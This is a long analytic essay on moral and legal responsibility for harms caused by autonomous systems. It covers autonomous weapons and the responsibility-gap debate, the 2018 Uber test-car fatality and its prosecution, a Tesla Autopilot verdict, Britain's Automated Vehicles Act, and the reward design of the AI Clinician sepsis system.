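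It isn't clear that the example of child soldiers helps Sparrow. Most people would blame the adults who armed the children, partly because those adults gave decisions about life and death to someone who could not be held responsible for them. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon might be to blame for the same reason. Sparrow could reply that this is blame for sending the weapon, not for the killings themselves.

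### Putting the machine on trial

Sparrow takes seriously the idea of punishing a machine. An army could restrain it, give it electric shocks, destroy it, or dock its wages if it were paid. He doubts that any of this would be punishment, because punishment has to make its target suffer. The suffering would also have to matter morally, so that if the machine were innocent, we would feel that we had wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then defeat the purpose of keeping our own soldiers out of danger, because the machine would be one of those soldiers.

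Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that systems trained by reinforcement learning respond to something like praise and blame, since training adjusts them according to rewards and penalties. Goetze answers that this is more like retraining a dangerous dog, because the trainer wants to change the dog's behavior and does not treat it as a member of the moral community. Goetze argues that programming a weapon with moral rules would not change this, because following rules is different from being able to reflect on them critically.

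A better argument for holding machines responsible compares them to companies. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports that Christian List has proposed treating some AI systems like group agents and giving them a certain form of moral and legal responsibility. We blame and fine companies even though a company feels no pain, so Sparrow's requirement that a responsible party be able to suffer may be too strict. But a company has members who can feel ashamed, explain what went wrong and do better. The nearest equivalents for an AI system, which has no members, are the people who built it and put it to use, so the comparison suggests holding those people responsible.

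A pragmatic case for personhood would avoid these questions about inner life by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign when useful, as it does with companies. A legislature could, for instance, attach an insurance fund to a weapon or a vehicle so that victims can claim from it even when they can't find an owner. This might be good compensation policy, but it would not provide anyone who deserves blame, and the people behind the system could use its legal status to shield themselves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that proposals for new liability rules and "electronic personhood" tend either to underestimate the importance of human moral responsibility or to leave out how moral and social practices should change along with the law.

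In her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues that today's systems are not moral agents. She suggests that a future system might learn to behave in ways that show real regard for others, and could then bear a marginal share of responsibility alongside the people who deployed it. She calls this argument speculative. For current machines, Sparrow's premise seems to hold.

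### Is the choice to deploy enough control?

His premise about the commander is easier to attack. An officer can't control what the weapon does in the air, but can decide whether to launch it, where and with what orders. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to make the officer responsible. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) point out that we reason similarly about drunk drivers. The driver may have had no control over the car when it crashed, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

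Tracing blame back to an earlier decision works well for reckless officers. Someone who sends an untested weapon over a crowded town is much like a drunk driver, who did something wrong before the crash. But suppose an officer chose a thoroughly tested weapon, kept it away from civilians and had good evidence that it would respect a surrender. If we trace the massacre back to this officer's decision, we find no wrongdoing there. The officer is responsible for deploying the weapon, but hardly guilty of a war crime.

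In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command solves the problem. The officer's superiors may have been careless, by approving the weapon too early or allowing its use in unsuitable places. But a chain of command only distributes duties, and doesn't guarantee that somebody breached one.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose getting that guarantee by having someone in a prestigious office agree in advance, as a condition of holding it, to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. That person would be responsible because they consented, even though they didn't control the machines. The relatives of the dead soldiers would know whom to confront, and a court might know whom to charge. But it is doubtful that consent can make someone guilty, since a person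 who agrees to take the blame for a stranger's burglary is still not guilty of it.

Porter's thesis makes the most general argument of this kind, because it rejects Matthias's premise that responsibility always requires control and knowledge. One of her examples is a missile that uses machine learning to find and destroy a terrorist group's munitions factory in the mountains. The strike kills nobody, but debris contaminates a village's only source of drinking water, and a hundred people are in grave danger until aid arrives. Nobody involved foresaw this. Porter holds that the harm is still morally attributable to the principals who delegated the task, including those who used the missile on the ground and those who designed, constrained and approved it for that purpose. She treats delegation as an exception to the usual conditions, so that responsibility passes back from the proxy to whoever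 appointed it.

Porter separately considers whether the principals also deserve blame, and her standard is strict. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they considered only the likelihood and severity of harm and left moral values out of the assessment, or if the mission did not justify the risk they imposed on others. An engineer could therefore calculate every probability correctly and still be to blame.

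On her account, someone is to blame in more cases than on Sparrow's, but not in all. If the mission justified the risk and everyone took proper care, the harm is attributable to several people and none of them is blameworthy. The exception for delegation also needs a stronger defence than the comparison with human proxies, because human proxies can refuse an order or report a problem. Under the framework that Porter later published with colleagues, the one applied to the ship collision, an outcome is attributable to people only if they had control and knowledge. By that standard, the contaminated water is attributable to the principals only if they could reasonably have foreseen something like it.

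### What do the relatives need?

When Sparrow says that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, he could mean that someone must be able to answer for them or that someone must deserve punishment. He argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, which requires a person who can answer, but he also appeals to war crimes trials, which require a person who is guilty. Several replies to his argument amount to saying that a person who can answer is enough.

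Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, neither the machine nor anyone else is a fitting target for blame, so it was a mistake to demand a responsible party. Matthias accepts a similar conclusion about a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. In his view, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

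But the bombing differs from the sandstorm in an important way, which Himmelreich's definition of a gap captures. Munch and colleagues quote its three conditions:

1. A "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs and decide but cannot be responsible, does something.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. A normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Unlike a sandstorm, which is not an agent, the aircraft took over a decision for which a human pilot would have been responsible. Tigard may be right that it is pointless to look for a culprit who doesn't exist. Sparrow objects to the army's decision to replace the pilot, and one can share that objection while agreeing with Tigard.

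Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks we have too many responsible people rather than none. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He models this on the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an answer, even if he can only tell them that he took care and could not have prevented it.

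When an AI system causes harm, many people fit this description. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed a self-driving car to speed up when the road is clear, but its software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it, because adding another responsible person doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. The engineers, testers, officials and officers behind Sparrow's aircraft would all be answerable for the dead soldiers in the same way.

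Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma. In practice we can't demand answers from everyone, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could volunteer, which would make it fair to turn to that person first. This also improves on Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, because an office-holder who contributed to the deployment was already answerable and so is not taking the blame for a stranger's act.

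Answerability without fault is not blame, and a critic can say that the gap in blame remains. Kiener replies by asking why we would still need blame if people reliably answered for what they had done. If their answers revealed that someone was at fault, blame could follow. I would find this more persuasive for cars than for weapons

An army might choose autonomous weapons so that none of its members would be to blame. An officer who chose them for that reason would be at fault, but that motive could be very hard to prove.

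Goetze accepts that nobody may be to blame but argues that people can still owe the victims a response. If a small child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up, even though they didn't pour it. Goetze calls the relationship behind this duty moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Sparrow also used parents as a comparison, but to show that their responsibility ends when their children leave home. Goetze thinks we expect something of parents even when their adult child commits a violent crime.

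Engineers are entangled with a weapon because they chose its training data, set its rewards and decided when its training was finished. Suppose drones mistake a mountain village for an insurgent compound and shoot a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The engineers, along with those who authorised and used the drones, should apologise, explain what happened and offer compensation where possible. The engineers should also change the system, or perhaps give up military work.

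Kiener and Goetze would ask much the same of these people in practice, although Kiener regards them as already responsible and Goetze thinks they have a duty to take responsibility. Goetze holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. Oddly, this implies that an engineer who sees weapons design as just a job would owe the girl's family less than a devoted colleague who did identical work. Kiener avoids this because he derives the obligations from the role itself.

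### Can a gap be a good thing?

All of these replies treat a gap as something to close or explain away. Danaher argues that a gap is welcome for some decisions, though not all. He has in mind tragic choices, such as when a doctor can save only one of two patients and must fail the other. People facing such a choice may persuade themselves that there is no real conflict, pass the decision to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Giving the decision to a machine could relieve the doctor without burdening another person, but only if we accept that no human is responsible for it.

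Munch and colleagues think there is a reason to welcome responsibility gaps even when nobody faces a tragic choice. They imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid. Both are equally accurate, and both sometimes deny people money they are owed. When officials decide, an error can make somebody responsible for a wrong, which is bad for that person even if nobody ever finds out. To support this, they describe a parent whose daughter Anna was injured in a fight with another girl. One girl attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody can find out which. The parent would still hope that Anna was not the attacker. They conclude that the government has a reason to choose the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

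In war, they probably do outweigh it. A responsibility gap would spare a pilot from becoming a war criminal, but the soldiers would still be dead, and Sparrow's premise concerns the respect owed to them. The assumption that people and machines make the same errors is also doubtful here. Goetze recounts an experience of Paul Scharre, who led a sniper team in Afghanistan. The Taliban sent out a small girl as a scout, and she radioed the team's position. Scharre believes the law would have allowed them to shoot her, but none of them ever suggested it. He worries that an autonomous weapon would not distinguish between what is legal and what is right.

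### Three officers and a missile

Gaps in blame are older than AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce them too. For example, three officers decide by majority vote whether to launch a missile. All three vote yes, and the missile kills civilians. Each officer can correctly say that voting no would have changed nothing, because the other two votes were enough. If responsibility requires the power to have prevented the outcome, nobody is responsible for the launch.

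Changing the voting rule can move the responsibility gap but not easily remove it. If a launch requires all three votes, any officer could have prevented it, so all three are responsible if it goes wrong. But suppose the missile was meant to intercept an attack on a city, all three officers vote no, and the attack succeeds. No officer could have secured a launch alone, so nobody is responsible for the failure to launch.

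On a strict view of control, people are responsible for a result only if they had a vote that would have prevented it whatever the others did. By this standard, when people vote simultaneously and the missile may or may not be launched, only a dictatorship avoids responsibility gaps. To avoid a gap whichever result occurs, someone must be able to guarantee that the missile stays on the ground, and someone must be able to guarantee a launch. These must be the same person, because two people could use their powers at once, and the missile can't be both launched and not launched. That person can force either result, which makes the others' votes pointless.

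This is a difficulty for Sparrow, because if the possibility of a gap were enough to rule out a weapon, it would also rule out many weapons that human committees control. Most people would probably conclude instead that this idea of control is too strict. Under the NESS test used for the ship, each yes vote is a cause of the launch, since any two yes votes are sufficient and each is necessary within that pair. Each officer also made a decision, so we can ask for their reasons and blame them if the reasons were bad. The same is true of the people who approve and deploy an autonomous weapon. The aircraft case differs from the committee case in that no person decided on the particular attack.

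### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which can arise separately.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | An avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient because it came from an AI system |
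| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system, which is harder to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who consider only the technical benefits |

These replies address different kinds of responsibility. Kiener and Goetze offer ways to give victims answers, which addresses accountability but leaves open whether anyone is culpable. An insurance fund would compensate victims without explaining what happened. Active responsibility concerns what people do before anyone dies. An army could have a clear rule about whom to court-martial and still employ engineers who never consider how their weapon might respond to someone surrendering.

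As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, which means designing the whole system, including the technology and the people and institutions around it, to align with the relevant human reasons and capacities. For Sparrow's aircraft, alignment with human reasons would presumably mean that it holds its fire when soldiers surrender, because surrender is a reason not to kill them. Alignment with human capacities would mean that the people in charge understand what the aircraft can do and have a realistic chance to intervene. Meaningful human control therefore requires more than having a human approve each attack. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who rely on a computer to mark objects on their screens as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but if the computer has marked a friendly aircraft as an enemy, that decision is based on the computer's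 error.

Sparrow also doubts that countries would keep requiring human approval. He expects air combat to become so fast that people often won't have time to decide. The radio link between a weapon and its supervisor is an obvious target for the enemy, and a weapon that can fight without the link will survive longer. Once one country has weapons that don't wait for approval, others will have a strong incentive to copy it. A country that insisted on meaningful human control would therefore be at a military disadvantage, and might have to accept slower weapons than its enemy's.

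## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, but a trained operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and could have taken over at any moment by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government. It draws on the car's data and on video from a camera pointed at Vasquez.

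### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which used lidar, radar and cameras. The car was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and then kept changing how it classified her.

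| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
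| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changes in classification mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane.

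The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she was crossing, because the designers had not provided for jaywalkers. The software could in principle predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions, but only from the pedestrian's observed movement and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked because she had moved further into the lane.

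### Why the car did not brake

Uber's designers had limited how hard the system could brake, to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system treated the situation as an emergency and followed these steps:

1. It held back braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator.
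2. If the danger remained but braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, it braked up to the limits.
3. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

The emergency began 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked only after the impact.

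A rough calculation shows the effect of Uber's braking limits. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at v = 19.3 metres per second (about 43 mph). A car braking at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At Uber's maximum of 7 m/s², this is about 27 metres. The Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have slowed the car only to about 35 mph, because the force had to build up so gently.

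Uber told investigators that it introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. This was a real concern because other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, and sudden braking would make such collisions more likely. But the design relied almost entirely on the operator in the situations where there was least time to react.

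The Volvo also had its own system that warned drivers about pedestrians and braked automatically. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model towards a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on, so the conflict could have been solved earlier.

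### The decisions behind the crash

Matthias's argument about learning machines doesn't help Uber much. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but people had decided to discard the tracking record, delay braking and switch off Volvo's system. They also knew the software would make mistakes, because the tests were meant to find them.

Jaywalking was foreseeable too. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters, but it had not prepared its software for them.

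Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. To put more cars on the road, Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. A second person might have spotted a hazard or discouraged the driver from using a phone. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The self-driving unit had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

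The video shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

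Arizona's governor had issued an executive order allowing companies to test automated cars. A company with an operator in the car did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. The federal road safety agency asked developers for safety reports, but these were voluntary and the agency did not evaluate them.

Using the categories that Porter and colleagues applied to the ship collision, we can separate what each actor did:

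| Actor | What they did or failed to do | Kind of occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| The driving system | Misclassified Herzberg and did not brake in time | Decision\* and omission\* |
| Vasquez | Did not watch the road | Omission |
| Uber's engineers and managers | Designed the braking rules, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second operator | Decisions |
| Uber's supervisors | Rarely checked the video | Omission |
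| Arizona | Did not review safety plans before allowing tests | Omission |
| Herzberg | Crossed away from a crosswalk | Action |

The NTSB lists Herzberg's own action among the factors that contributed to her death because she crossed in front of an approaching car, despite signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Her action partly explains the crash, but it does little to excuse Uber, which was testing in a city where people cross roads in the wrong place. The NTSB could also have listed the brick pattern on the central reservation, which looked like a footpath leading to the road. It describes the bricks, which Tempe replaced with rocks after the crash, but does not count them as a contributing factor.

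### Who faced charges

The case first went to a prosecutor in another county, Yavapai. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), this was to avoid a conflict of interest, because the local county had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In a letter returning the case to the local prosecutor, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no further reasons. She wrote the letter eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, so she did not have its final conclusions.

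Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Nearly three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was a felony, but a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019), but only Vasquez was held criminally liable.

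Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying she was reading a messaging program that Uber employees used, on a work phone resting on her right knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that her own phone was in her purse, that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial jury had to decide between these accounts.

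The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed failures by Uber and Arizona as contributing factors. Under its rules, the agency does not assign fault or blame. Its findings describe how the crash happened and leave open whether Vasquez deserved more blame than the people who designed her job.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can play a similar role for an automated system. When the system fails, a nearby person who had little control over it takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

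Vasquez fits only part of this description. She didn't control how the software classified objects, but she could have watched the road, and that would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. It was therefore fair to blame her, and Porter and colleagues write that she had "certainly been acting negligently". The stronger complaint, which they also raise, is that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

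How much blame Vasquez deserves also depends on whether Uber gave her a reasonable job. Her duties were mostly clear, which is one of the criteria for assigning roles fairly. Operators had to watch the road, keep their hands and feet close to the controls and intervene in an emergency, and they could not use phones. Uber had put the phone rule in a general policy booklet that operators did not sign, but it also reviewed the rule with them in their first week. Vasquez can hardly have thought that streaming television was acceptable.

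It is harder to say whether the job was achievable. The Arizona State Law Journal questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have reacted to the alarm in 0.2 seconds, but Vasquez's job was to watch continuously, and someone doing that would have had seconds. People are bad at watching a machine for hours when it rarely needs help, and they get worse as failures become rarer, a problem known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her a performance award.

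The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explains a wandering gaze better than it explains the television show. Her account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had not yet had time to become complacent on that trip. Long experience with a reliable car may still have made using the phone seem harmless. That would make her conduct easier to understand, and it would also have been a reason for Uber to watch its operators more closely.

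Operators did have conflicting duties. They had to watch the road but also look at the tablet to record unusual events as soon as they safely could. This conflict probably did not cause the crash, because Vasquez was not using the tablet. Her lawyers' account could suggest a second conflict, if Uber expected operators to read work messages while driving. But nothing in the company's rules supports this, and its ban on phone use is evidence against it.

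Vasquez failed at a clear job that a person could do for a few minutes but not reliably over many shifts. Her lawyer told the court that by leaving her without a second employee, Uber had made such a crash a matter of "when", not "if". The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Both can be right, because the lawyer was describing Uber's decision and the prosecutor was describing hers. Uber's managers had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, so they could reasonably foresee that some would stop paying attention, and they could have kept the second operator. They therefore seem to meet the knowledge and control conditions for moral responsibility, and the failure to supervise looks like a breach of a duty to the public. It is less clear whether this was a crime. Polk gave no reasons for not prosecuting Uber, so we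 can't tell whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law made the company too difficult to prosecute.

### How people divide blame between driver and car

People other than prosecutors also focus on the driver. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car. The first drove, the second could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some versions, the first driver was doing the right thing and the second overrode it. In others, the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

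In a study by Awad and colleagues, if only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash fits the second case, because the software failed to avoid Herzberg, and Vasquez failed to correct it. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggest setting safety standards by law instead of leaving them to the courts.

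Another experiment, by Beckers and colleagues (2022), makes the pattern more worrying. Its finding is also the paper's title: *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. An operator like Vasquez, who could have prevented the crash, is relatively easy to blame, but people might also blame an operator who had no realistic chance to intervene.

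These experiments measure reactions to short descriptions, though. A jury hears from engineers and sees internal documents, which may make a company's decisions seem as concrete as a driver's glance at a phone.

### A jury that split the fault

The jury in Benavides v. Tesla did hear such evidence. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

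In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, with Tesla's share roughly $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla said it would appeal and argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

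The jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, which fits the pattern that Awad and colleagues found. But Tesla had to pay about $243 million in total. A civil court can assign most of the fault to a distracted driver and still make the manufacturer pay for its own decisions. In the criminal proceedings over Herzberg's death, which had no comparable way of dividing fault, prosecutors charged the safety driver and cleared Uber.

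Another difference is that McGee was a customer using a product, while Vasquez was an employee whom Uber had trained and paid to watch the road. Her job arguably gave her a stronger duty to pay attention. It also gave Uber more power over how she worked than Tesla had over how McGee drove, including the power to put a second person in her car.

### A law that makes a company responsible for the driving

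Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a crash happens. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine this company or suspend the authorisation. The company and its managers can also be prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result.

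The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the vehicle is driving itself, they are generally immune from prosecution for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They still have other duties, such as insuring the vehicle. If the vehicle signals them to take over, it must give them enough time to do so, and the immunity ends once that time has passed. This avoids the worst version of the crumple zone, in which a car hands over control a moment before a crash and the human takes the blame.

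The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needed further regulations to take effect. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the new division of responsibility does not yet protect ordinary drivers.

The Act's immunity would not have protected Vasquez either. Under the Act, a vehicle is not driving autonomously if someone is monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately, which was her job. The immunity is for people who are allowed to stop watching, so a safety driver in a test car remains responsible as a driver.

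## Software that recommends treatment for sepsis

Software that recommends treatment for sepsis does nothing to the patient until a doctor accepts its recommendation, whereas a safety driver has to interrupt software that is already acting. The doctor may be unable to tell whether the advice is good, and may have no safe way to ignore it. It is therefore not obvious that the doctor is responsible for the result, even though people have delegated only the advice.

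The AI Clinician is a well-documented research system for treating sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in their 2018 paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, as a way to choose doses for individual patients in intensive care.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as aiming for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, starting with fluids and adding vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Many doctors now doubt that one target suits everyone and disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

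### How the AI Clinician chose a dose

The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards and penalties. Such software usually learns by trying things out. Nobody could let it experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues had 17,083 suitable admissions and used 80% of them for training. The method had five steps:

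1. *States.* They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
2. *Actions.* They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, from none to very high. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 possible combinations.
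3. *Transitions.* They counted how often patients in state s who received combination a moved to state s′ four hours later. This gave a probability T(s′ | s, a). They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would not recommend something doctors had hardly ever tried.
4. *Rewards.* A patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
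5. *Policy.* The algorithm calculated the value of each combination in each state, Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)[R(s′) + γV(s′)]. The sum runs over all possible next states. R is the reward, V is the value of the next state if the best doses follow, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The system recommends the combination with the highest Q.

The AI Clinician's policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. The researchers tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. Those patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

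### What the reward leaves out

The numbers +100 and −100 were the system's only information about what counts as a good result. A patient who went home after a week earned the same reward as one who was still on a ventilator on day 90. The reward did not count lasting kidney damage, pain or the patient's wishes. It didn't count the use of scarce beds either, although in Britain a patient on vasopressors needs a bed in intensive care or a high-dependency unit. Komorowski and colleagues also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. This was sensible for training, but it meant the system could not learn when to stop treatment.

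Jeter and colleagues argued in 2019 that the system's reward should give more weight to immediate goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had chosen 90-day survival because it is what matters to patients. They cited evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can make long-term survival worse. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against treatment that merely makes the numbers look good.

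This is a good argument for rewarding survival rather than blood pressure, but not for rewarding survival alone. To include other outcomes in the reward, someone would have to decide, for example, how much extra risk of kidney failure is acceptable for a slightly better chance of survival. Patients would disagree about that, and a single reward function applies the same tradeoff to all of them.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the AI Clinician to explain the semantic gap between what people want from a system and what they specify. Doctors intend to treat and cure the patient, but the specification is to choose actions that will probably lead to higher-scoring states. The paper attributes the gap to the complexity of the setting, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

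Specifying a goal is especially difficult for sepsis treatment because doctors disagree about which treatment is best, and best practice changes as new drugs and bacteria appear. Doctors therefore can't write down the correct policy, whereas the manager who measured a support agent by ticket speed could have written down a better goal.

The system also has less information than a doctor because it uses only the electronic record. Nobody can record all the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breath, so the system might recommend giving more fluid to a patient who is visibly swollen with it. A doctor would also want to know whether a patient has been improving or getting worse all day, but the system makes the same recommendation in both cases if the current readings are the same.

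The third cause is weaker in advisory software, because a person still decides. But Burton and colleagues point out that a busy doctor may come to accept recommendations without questioning them. A doctor who works out every treatment independently benefits less from the software.

Machine learning can produce behaviour that nobody knows how to specify. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem of the semantic gap. Developers no longer have to write down the intended behaviour in full, but they must show that the learned behaviour matches it.

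### Testing advice without following it

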